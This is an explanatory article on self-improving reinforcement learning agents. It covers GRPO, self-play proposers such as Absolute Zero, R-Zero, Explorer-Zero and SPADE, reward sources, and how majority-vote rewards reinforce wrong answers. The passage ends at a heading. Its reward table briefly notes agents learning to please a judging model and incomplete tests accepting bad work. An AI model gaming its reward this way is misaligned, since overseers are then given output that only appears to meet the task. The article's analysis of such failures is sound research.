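# Self-improving reinforcement learning agents and the transfer of their skills to new tasks

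## What a self-improving agent is and what people still supply

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A self-improving agent carries out part of this process itself. It may generate its own practice tasks, score its own attempts, or select the experiences it learns from. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for the term. The agent's own experience must drive the changes, the changes must persist and affect later behaviour, and the agent must initiate some exploration itself instead of relying only on data and schedules from engineers. The survey describes self-improvement without any human intervention as an aspiration, not the norm.

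Most current self-improving agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that generates text. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ). θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and Σ is the harness, which consists of the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. An agent can improve itself by changing either. Updating the weights is slow and takes a lot of computation but affects everything the model does, while edits to the harness are quick and easy to undo. Evidence about one kind of change may not hold for the other. If an agent performs better late in a conversation only because it can still read the earlier part, it has changed neither its weights nor its harness, and the improvement is lost when the conversation ends.

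### The training loop

In a task such as writing a Python function that returns the second-largest number in a list, the agent is the language model together with its harness. The environment is whatever the agent acts on and gets results from, in this case a computer that runs Python. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has seen so far; a language model's policy gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. A rollout is one complete attempt, from reading the task to handing in the code. The reward is the attempt's score, such as 1 if the function passes a set of hidden tests and 0 if it fails any. The verifier is the program that runs the tests. If two of eight rollouts pass, the solve rate on this task is 0.25.

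Training adjusts the agent's weights to maximize the expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A coding or mathematics problem with a single final answer has only one reward. An agent that works through a website or a long research task may take hundreds of actions before receiving any reward, so it is hard to tell which actions led to it.

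A self-improving loop that trains weights runs in this order:

1. Obtain a task, either from a fixed collection or from a proposer, a model that generates tasks.
2. Let the solver, the model in training, attempt the task several times.
3. Score each attempt with the verifier.
4. Filter out tasks and attempts that carry no useful signal.
5. Update the weights so that better attempts become more likely.
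6. Repeat with the updated model.

The repetition matters because the model's own attempts are its training data, and they change as it improves. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek tested this by training only on correct attempts. Early in training, attempts from the current model worked about as well as stored attempts from the starting model, but later they worked clearly better.

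### Group relative policy optimization

The same work introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the update rule in most recent studies. An earlier standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of similar size to predict how much reward to expect, and compares the actual reward with that prediction. GRPO does without the second network. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and treats their average reward as the expectation. For n attempts with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the normalised advantage of attempt i is

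Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

In the example above, with two passes in eight attempts, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes extra weight. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), some researchers omit this step because it favours questions on which nearly all attempts get the same result. But omitting it reduces the weight of questions with a few correct answers among many wrong ones, which may be the most instructive.

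When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *OR Else* (2026) explains that programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The task still gives the model no direction in which to improve, which is one reason for the filtering step.

The update then changes the weights so as to increase the following quantity, averaged over the group:

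min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β·KL

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of the attempt under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Clipping removes the gain from pushing this ratio outside a narrow band around 1, and ε sets the width of the band. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference copy of the model, and β sets the size of the penalty. In the basic version, every part of an attempt receives the same advantage, so a correct step in a failed solution becomes less likely along with the mistake.

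### AlphaZero as a model of self-play

Much of the appeal of agents that supply their own training experience comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues started it from random weights and gave it no human games (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

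AlphaZero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move in a training game, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, and this search produces better move probabilities than the network alone. At the end of the game, the rules determine a score of −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to those from the search. Because the program plays against itself, the difficulty rises with its strength, and nobody has to design a series of exercises.

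AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

People still gave AlphaZero the complete rules of each game, which it used to simulate the position after any move, recognise the end of a game and score it. The researchers also matched the network's inputs and outputs to the board, scaled the random exploration to the typical number of legal moves, and capped the length of games. Although the training method was general, they trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

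### What people supply to language-model loops

Few tasks outside games come with exact rules and a perfect simulator. A self-improvement loop built on a language model makes up for this partly with a pretrained model and partly with other human work. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a useful comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developers trained with GRPO alone, without the usual worked solutions to imitate.

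| Input from people | AlphaZero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Random weights | DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained language model |
| Tasks | The starting position of each game | Questions in mathematics, coding and logic |
| Environment | Exact game rules, run as a simulator | A single written exchange; a compiler for code |
| Verifier | Win, draw or loss under the rules | Answer matching, test cases and a format check |
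| Prompts or interface | Board-shaped inputs and outputs | A template that asks for reasoning, then an answer |
| Stopping rule | 700,000 training steps | 10,400 training steps |

The pretrained model is probably the largest thing people supply, since it contains what the network has learned from a vast body of text. Reinforcement learning without worked solutions raised R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The starting model could therefore already solve some of the problems, whereas AlphaZero started from a random network that could not have beaten a strong opponent.

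Each step of the run used 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each. At step 8,200 the developers also doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and accuracy and response length jumped. A learning curve like this one therefore reflects human decisions as well as the model's progress.

Later systems need people to supply fewer of these things. Absolute Zero, for example, generates its own coding problems, though people still provide the Python interpreter that checks them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) arranges such systems in five levels, from L0 to L4. At L0, people provide an answer or judgement for each training example. At L1, reusable evaluators based on human criteria replace these. At L2, rewards come from other evidence, such as the outcome of running a program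 or the model's own confidence. At L3, the system also generates or selects its tasks and environments. L4 is an idealised loop in which tasks, rewards and policy develop together, while people set the intent and the safety constraints and keep independent oversight.

By this measure, R1-Zero's reward belongs at L0 because each question came with its own answer or tests, even though a program did all the scoring. The ladder describes how much ongoing work people do, not capability or safety. Less of that work can mean more undetected error. For instance, a reward based on agreement among a model's answers can reinforce a mistake that the answers share.

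### New instances, harder instances and new domains

An agent's score on its training tasks may rise only because the agent has adapted to those tasks. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a gain as self-improvement to the extent that it persists on tasks the agent never encountered while improving, and counts the rest as task fitting.

Unfamiliar tasks can differ from the training tasks in three ways. A new instance is another problem of the same type and difficulty, such as writing a function that returns the third-largest number. A harder instance is a more difficult problem of the same type, such as finding the third-largest number in a stream of data too large to store. A new domain changes the kind of task or the environment, as when an agent trained on Python problems has to book a flight on a website. Success on new or harder instances in the training environment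 is called in-domain generalisation. A gain or loss in performance in other environments is called cross-domain transfer.

Success on one of these tests does not guarantee success on another. Xu and colleagues compared several agents that edit their own harness while the model's weights stay fixed. In a game called Farm, the agent HyperAgents scored 1.179 on new instances at the training difficulty, and another agent, AHE, scored 1.080. On harder instances, AHE did better, scoring 1.069 to HyperAgents' 0.942.

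### Recursive self-improvement

An agent can improve for thousands of rounds without getting better at improving. R1-Zero, for example, used the same update rule throughout training, and people had written that rule before training began. Recursive self-improvement, as Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) define it in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, also requires that a system's gains strengthen its capacity to produce further gains.

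The idea dates back to at least the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel Machine, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, whenever it can prove that the change will increase its expected future reward. Present systems test changes instead of proving that they will help. HyperAgents, for example, contains an improver that edits the agent's code, and the improver's own code can be edited too.

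Good evidence of recursion would be that the improver from round ten produces larger gains than the improver from round one, given the same starting agent and computing budget. A rising score alone is not enough. According to Wu and colleagues, experiments have shown systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them, but have not established that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

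### Two expectations

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect learning from experience to outgrow learning from human data. They argue that high-quality human text is running out and cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made. Any fixed method of producing synthetic data will fall behind as the agent gets stronger, whereas data from the agent's own interactions can improve as it does. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more with a proof checker. They also argue that human judges limit an agent, because it cannot discover a strategy whose value the judges fail to recognise. They therefore propose basing rewards on measured consequences, such as exam results or the strength of a material.

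AlphaProof supports the argument, but in a favourable setting, because a proof checker can determine whether each attempted proof is correct. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents such as AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. They argue that this can change because agents can now act in the wider digital world.

The opposing expectation is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a language model more reliable at what it could already do, an effect called sharpening. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Trained models did better when k was 1, but their starting models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion weights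 led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the starting model's solutions to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, they found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reached a similar result with a different method, comparing 20 published models with the models they were trained from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from answering correctly more often. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting those that only the starting model solved. The starting model might have solved some of these problems with more tries, so even this small figure may overstate how many were newly within reach.

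Some evidence suggests that training does more than sharpen abilities the starting model already has. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent for knowledge tasks that scored higher with its best of two attempts than its starting model did with its best of sixteen. The agent also solved some problems of a kind that the developers had excluded from training because the starting model never solved them. But Yue and colleagues saw starting models catch up at hundreds of attempts, far more than sixteen, so sharpening remains a possible explanation. Studies of the network's internals are also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features related to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the starting model, given 64 attempts at each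 problem, could solve all 29 that training had apparently fixed. Yet a further 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

The two expectations are less opposed than they look. Yue and colleagues studied existing methods, mostly on problems with a single written answer, and called for longer training, better exploration and interaction over many steps. GRPO can learn from a task only if at least one attempt in the group does better than the others, so a model cannot learn directly from problems it never solves. But GRPO can turn occasional success into reliable success, and a model with that skill may then sometimes solve a problem that was previously beyond it. How far a model can progress this way depends heavily on a steady supply of tasks that it currently solves sometimes but not always.

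## Generating tasks at the right difficulty

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a task if all eight attempts in a group pass or all eight fail, because every advantage is then zero. If only one attempt passes, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38.

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both passes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is over 99% when p is 0.5, about 57% when p is 0.1, and under 8% when p is 0.01. A fixed collection of tasks therefore becomes less useful during training, because the number of tasks the model always solves grows. A proposer can supply new tasks, but it needs its own reward, which determines the tasks it learns to generate.

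### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model to be both proposer and solver. Their only example task was a function that returns its input unchanged. Every task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it, and the solver has to work out one of the three from the others. Take a program that doubles each number in a list and adds up the results:

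- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input [1, 2, 3] and must predict the output, 12.
- In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output 12 and must find an input that produces it. The list [6] is as good an answer as [1, 2, 3].
- In induction, the solver sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and must write the program. Python tests the program on further pairs that the solver has not seen, so a list of memorised answers fails.

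One round of training runs as follows:

1. The proposer reads several earlier tasks and writes a different one. For deduction and abduction it writes a program and an input. For induction it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Python runs the program. The system rejects programs that crash, that use packages able to damage the computer, or that give different outputs on two runs. For the rest, Python's output becomes the correct answer.
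3. The model attempts the task several times as solver, which gives an estimate of the solve rate, s.
4. The proposer receives a reward of 1 − s, or zero if s is exactly 0 or 1.
5. The solver receives 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one.
6. A single update trains the model on both roles.

The update rule differs slightly from GRPO because it compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type, not with the rewards for other attempts at the same task. An attempt at an impossible task therefore gets a negative advantage instead of zero, but it still gives the model no example of a better answer.

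The puzzles contain no mathematics problems as such, yet Zhao and colleagues found large gains on six mathematics benchmarks. They trained two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion weights each. The general model's average score rose 10.9 points, from 27.5% to 38.4%. The Coder model, which had extra training on code, rose 15.2 points, from 23.9% to 39.1%. Six comparison models, trained by reinforcement learning on human-curated coding problems, gained 0.65 points on average.

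That average overstates the contrast. Four of the six comparison models started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model that already scored 37.0%, so they had less room to improve. The two that started from the Coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than 15.2. But the self-trained Coder model finished only about two points above the instruction-tuned model, which had never practised these puzzles. Some of the gain may therefore reflect ability the model already had from pretraining, as the sharpening account would predict.

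Larger models gained more:

| Starting model | Code average | Mathematics average | Overall gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |

The larger models' extra gain came almost entirely from mathematics, since the gain on code was about the same for the smallest and largest Coder models. Size is not the only factor, because Llama, which started out weaker, gained less than a Qwen model with fewer than half as many weights.

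The proposer's reward seems to have contributed little to these results. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the general 7-billion-parameter model's overall average fell by 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. Removing the earlier tasks from the proposer's prompt lowered it by 3.0 points, and training on deduction alone lowered it by 3.5. *CompassPlay* (2026), a later study of proposer rewards, reran the method on the Coder model with three random seeds. The difficulty reward beat solver-only training on code, 56.9% to 55.0%, but not on mathematics, where the scores were 47.7% and 48.0%. Solver-only training was run only once, so the small difference in mathematics means little. But both mathematics scores are well above the untrained model's 40.5%, which suggests that the transfer came mostly from solving a variety of checkable puzzles rather than from teaching the proposer to aim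 at a particular difficulty.

### What different rewards make a proposer look for

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the reward 1 − 2|s − ½|, which peaks at s = ½. The table compares it with Absolute Zero's reward for eight attempts. The last column gives s(1 − s), the variance of a pass-or-fail reward.

| Passes out of 8 | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
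| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's reward pushes the proposer toward the hardest tasks that the solver can still pass occasionally. However, a task that the solver rarely passes will often show no passes at all and receive no reward. With eight attempts at a task whose true solve rate is p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 0.26. With 64 attempts, the best value of p drops to about 0.06. The number of attempts therefore affects the difficulty of the tasks, even though it does not appear in the reward formula.

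The reward must be zero when the solve rate s is 0. *Self-Play Meets Skill Evolution* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions by searching, warns that a reward of 1 − s gives too much credit for unsolvable questions and destabilises training. The paper's reward peaks at intermediate solve rates and subtracts a penalty at 0 and 1.

R-Zero rewards the proposer most for questions that the solver has an even chance of answering correctly. Huang and colleagues justify this with a lower bound on the distance between the solver's current policy and the best one. The bound is s(1 − s)/(2β²), where s is the solver's probability of success and β controls how much randomness training preserves in the policy. It is largest at s = ½. This guarantees room for improvement on such questions, but because it is only a lower bound, it does not prove that harder questions offer less.

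R-Zero has no program to check the answers to the mathematics questions it generates, so s measures agreement between answers instead of verified correctness. R-Zero samples ten answers to each question, treats the most common one as correct and counts how many agree with it. An even split can mean that the question is hard or that it is ambiguous. The proposer and solver are separate models that start from the same weights and train in alternation.

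On seven mathematics benchmarks, R-Zero raised a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights from 42.6% to 49.9%, while Absolute Zero raised it to 46.4%. With 8 billion weights, the model reached 53.7% with R-Zero and 52.7% with Absolute Zero. R-Zero practised on mathematics and Absolute Zero on code, so these results do not show that R-Zero's reward is better. A cleaner comparison uses questions from R-Zero's own proposer before training, which brought the smaller model to 45.0% and the larger to 52.1%. Training the proposer therefore added 4.9 points on the smaller model and 1.6 on the larger.

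An older approach compares the learner with another agent. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) used a method called PAIRED to train small networks to navigate mazes. One network, the adversary, placed the walls, the start and the goal. Two others, the protagonist and the antagonist, tried to reach the goal. The adversary's reward was the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. This difference is an estimate of the protagonist's regret, which is how far its score falls short of the best possible one.

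An adversary rewarded only for making the protagonist fail can wall off the goal. Under PAIRED, this gives the adversary no reward because the protagonist and the antagonist both score zero. Since quicker solutions score higher, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. When the protagonist learns to solve such mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones. On a hand-designed labyrinth not used in training, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against the first kind of adversary and 0% for agents trained on random layouts.

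Regret can favour a task that the learner always fails but another agent solves. Under GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards, such a task produces no signal. Regret is also hard to measure, because the best possible score is usually unknown. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined the regret estimates that PAIRED's successors used in a simulated robot-navigation task. The estimates tracked the agent's success rate more than its regret, so the agent spent much of its training on layouts it had already mastered. The researchers instead sampled random layouts, measured the success rate p on each and trained on those with the highest p(1 − p). This simpler method beat the existing ones in four environments. Regret also worked well where the researchers could compute it exactly, so the weakness was in the estimates.

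Two tasks with the same solve rate may teach different skills, only one of them useful on other tasks. *CompassPlay* therefore rewards the proposer according to the direction in which a task would move the solver's weights. It calculates the weight change that would make the task's verified solution more likely, does the same for a set of reference problems, and sets the reward to the cosine of the angle between the two changes. The reward is 1 if both changes point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Only tasks with a solve rate strictly between 0 and 1 are eligible.

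With 32 human-written mathematics problems as the reference, this reward raised the Coder model's average to 58.4% on code and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% for Absolute Zero's reward. Although all the practice tasks were still code, the proposer's reward used the reference problems to define which direction counted as progress in mathematics, so the mathematics score no longer measures unaided transfer.

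Training on tasks at the edge of a model's ability also has limited effect on its performance on harder tasks. *Frontier Learning* (2026) used GRPO to train models on number puzzles, decimal arithmetic and the box-pushing game Sokoban, prioritizing difficulty levels where further training seemed most likely to help. It outperformed other methods mostly on easy and medium problems. On the hardest number puzzles and arithmetic problems, all the methods performed about equally.

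### Partial credit on long tasks

Tasks that take many steps make this problem worse, because a solver may complete most of the steps and still fail. If a solver succeeds once in a hundred attempts, all 16 attempts in a group get the same pass-or-fail reward about 85% of the time. In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) calculate that this figure would still be about 53% with 64 attempts, and that getting it below 5% would take at least 299 attempts per task.

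Explorer-Zero makes failed attempts informative by building each task from parts that a program can check. The proposer first explores an environment, such as a household described in text, then announces a candidate task and carries it out. Each time it completes a meaningful part, it can mark a subtask, and the system saves the environment's state. When it finishes, it writes the final task description and the system saves the end state. The solver can reach this state because the proposer has already done so. In one example, the proposer took a plate from a cabinet, cooled it in the fridge, marked the cooling as a subtask, and put the plate back.

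The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only the task description. It gets a reward of 1 if its final state matches the saved one. Otherwise its reward is the fraction of subtask states it reached, in any order.

Suppose a task has three subtasks and all eight attempts fail. Five complete no subtasks, two complete one and one completes two. Pass-or-fail rewards would give eight zeros and no signal. With partial credit of one third per subtask, the average reward is 0.17 and the standard deviation is 0.24. The attempt that completed two subtasks has an advantage of about +2.12, the two that completed one have +0.71, and the other five have −0.71. The model can therefore learn from the better failures. The signal disappears only if every attempt earns the same reward.

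The proposer receives the same kind of difficulty reward as in R-Zero, plus 0.3 for each subtask that does not repeat another and 0.3 for each kind of action it uses. Liu, Belli and colleagues found that a larger share of the proposer's actions contributed to the final task when it used subtasks, although such a bonus could encourage pointless ones. One proposer still marked logging in to a music service as a subtask, even though its prompt had ruled out routine setup. An attempt that completes every subtask but fails the task earns a reward of 1, the same as a success.

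The researchers tested the method in three environments. ALFWorld has household chores and ScienceWorld has simple science experiments, both described in text. In AppWorld, an agent writes code to control simulated phone and web applications. The models had 4 billion weights in the first two environments and 30 billion in AppWorld. The table gives the percentage of benchmark tasks completed.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
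|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero, adapted to these environments | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging Agents | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Explorer-Zero scored 7 to 19 points higher than Self-Challenging Agents, a method in which a fixed proposer writes each task together with a program to check it. Compared with training on human-written tasks, Explorer-Zero came within 3 points in AppWorld, whose creators had spent five months producing the data, but trailed by more than 10 points in ALFWorld. Training on both self-generated and human-written tasks worked best, though that run included 200 steps of self-play before its training on human-written tasks, and the extra training may explain part of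 its lead. All these results are for new tasks in the training environments, so they show in-domain generalisation and not transfer between environments.

Simpler versions of the method show where the gains came from. In AppWorld, the score was 29.5% when the proposer wrote tasks without first trying them out. Letting it act in the environment raised the score to 45.8%, and adding subtasks raised it to 59.7%. Subtasks changed both the tasks and the solver's rewards, so the last gain may not come from partial credit alone. With subtasks, the share of attempts that earned nothing ended near 22%, compared with 39% without them. The benefit was greatest on the most complex AppWorld tasks, where a pass-or-fail reward is least informative.

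### Generating whole environments

Explorer-Zero still needs people to supply the household or the applications. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model write the environments too. As the designer, the model writes a Python program with two functions. One starts an episode and returns the first observation, and the other takes the agent's action and returns the next observation and a reward. Such a program could implement a word-guessing game with feedback on each letter, or a simulated database that an agent must search and update. The same model also acts as the agent in these environments.

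The designer also writes a hint that explains the key idea without giving away the answer. The agent plays each environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the difference between the average scores serves as the regret. The agent with the hint takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist. The hint raised the average score from 0 to 1 in one environment, for a regret of 1, and from 0.30 to 0.65 in another, for a regret of 0.35. There is no regret if the environment is broken, because the hint does not help, or if it is easy, because the agent does not need the hint.

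In practice, regret supplies only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on the agent's win rate without the hint, and is highest when that rate is between 40% and 60%. This addresses a weakness of using regret alone, which can favour environments that the agent never solves without the hint. The designer also reads passages from a large collection of human-written documents, which help to prevent it from repeating itself. It can also revise earlier environments that produced high regret.

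In the main experiment the designer wrote only games, and Liu, Yu and colleagues tested the agent on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and logic puzzles. A model with 30 billion weights improved from 50.2% to 58.3%, compared with 53.0% after training on RLVE, a fixed set of human-engineered environments. Models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights gained less, 5.2 and 5.7 points. Most of the largest model's improvement was on problems that resemble the games. Its scores rose by 14 to 18 points on three of the four groups of logic puzzles, by 5.4 on science questions and by 4.1 on coding, but by only about 1 point on competition mathematics.

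In a separate experiment, the designer wrote environments in which an agent uses software tools to carry out a series of user requests. The 30-billion-parameter model gained 13.9 points on ACEBench-Agent, 5.7 on BFCL and 3.6 on τ²-bench, all tests of tool use. The designer was shown no tasks from these tests, but it was told to write tasks of the same general type, so this experiment provides less evidence about distant transfer than the games experiment.

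Further runs on games suggest that several parts of the system matter. Without the earlier environments to revise, the best average was 53.2%, and without the documents it was 53.5%. A fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5, a stronger OpenAI model, gave 53.0%. Adapting environments to the learner therefore seems to have helped more than using a stronger model to write them, although the fixed set also lacked the revision of earlier environments. The average fell to 40.5%, well below the untrained model, when the researchers both stopped training the designer and removed its earlier environments.

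The evidence for regret itself is weaker. A reward based on how far the agent's score departed from its recent average reached 55.9%, about 70% of the full gain. The researchers compared this with the whole blended reward, so the result does not show how much regret adds to the win-rate target. In the two smaller models, measured regret was negative for long periods, meaning that hints made the agent do worse, yet those models still improved.

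Absolute Zero's rewards were dependable because Python determined the correct output of each program. SPADE weakens this check because its designer writes entire environments, including the scoring rule, and a program that runs without errors can still reward the wrong thing. Difficulty also remains hard to control. Late in training, the agent's win rate was between 20% and 80% in only about a third of the environments that the designer had the budget to produce.

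## Choosing what supplies the reward

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a program that scores attempts reliably. A self-improving agent can get its rewards from a check outside the model, its own confidence, the agreement among its answers, or a judging model.

| Source of reward | Tasks it can score | Main cost | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check, such as running code or a proof checker | Tasks whose results a program can test | Building the environment and its tests | An incomplete test accepts bad work |
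| Model's own confidence | Any text | Almost none | The model becomes surer of its mistakes |
| Majority vote | Tasks with short answers that a program can compare | Several attempts per task, which GRPO makes anyway | A mistake shared by many attempts counts as correct |
| Judging model | Any text, including essays and advice | Running a second model on every attempt, and often human ratings to train it | The agent learns to please the judge instead of doing the task |

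### Outside checks

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides rewards that need no human answers into external and intrinsic ones. Some external rewards use tasks that are easier to check than to solve. Finding a formula for an integral can take a long search, for example, but a program can test a proposed formula numerically at a few points. Others use ordinary text. The model predicts how a document continues, and its prediction is scored against the real continuation. Intrinsic rewards come from the model alone, either from its confidence in one response or from agreement among several.

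He and colleagues consider external rewards more promising in the long run, because a compiler or proof checker stays equally reliable as the model improves. But these programs are reliable only for what they test. A proof checker can verify a proof of a formal statement, but not whether that statement captures the original question. A search engine can find relevant documents but does not determine whether an answer drawn from them is right.

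### How majority voting can reinforce a wrong answer

Confidence rewards use the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. One version, self-certainty, measures how far these probabilities are from equal. Others reward low entropy, which means the probability is concentrated on few tokens, or a high probability for the whole response. Majority voting, which R-Zero uses, instead gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that reaches the most common final answer.

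Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, but the model answers 10 half of the time, 12 in 30% of attempts and something else in the remaining 20%. With enough attempts, 10 wins the vote. If p is the probability of the majority answer and β is the weight of the KL penalty, the update that best balances the reward against the penalty changes p to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the first update raises the wrong answer from 50% to about 73%. Repeating the update gives:

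| Updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 2 | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

If 12 had started at 50%, the same arithmetic would have made the model almost certain of the right answer.

He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 under two conditions. First, the same answer must win every vote, which is likely when the model makes many attempts. Second, each update must cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum, because real training takes only a small step each time. If every update reached the optimum, the gap between the probability and 1 would eventually be multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, or about 0.37 in this example.

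The result also depends on which model the KL penalty measures drift from. The proof uses the current model in each round, so the reference point moves as training proceeds. If the penalty always measured drift from the original model, the wrong answer in the example would stop at 73%.

He and colleagues checked the prediction on four mathematics problems, training on each one separately with 1,024 attempts per step. The majority answer's share rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% after 50 steps. They extended the argument to confidence rewards, which also sharpen the model's initial preferences. Whether this sharpening helps depends on how often the model's preferred answers are right.

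### Early gains and later collapse

On a full training set, intrinsic rewards work well at first. He et al. trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with rewards based on majority voting and once with rewards based on the true answers. Early in training, the majority-vote version scored as well as or better than the other on three competition benchmarks. After that, its reward kept rising while its benchmark accuracy fell.

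The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of attempts for five intrinsic rewards. These settings mostly affected how soon performance declined rather than whether it declined. Even with the most stable combination, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because every extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. However, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that self-certainty collapsed in every setting tested, while majority voting succeeded only with models specialised in mathematics.

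He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training did not change whether the model's preferred answer was correct, but it made the model more confident in that answer. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the two that improved, the attempts with the highest reward were usually correct even though the model's preferred answer was initially wrong.

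### Why wrong votes can still help

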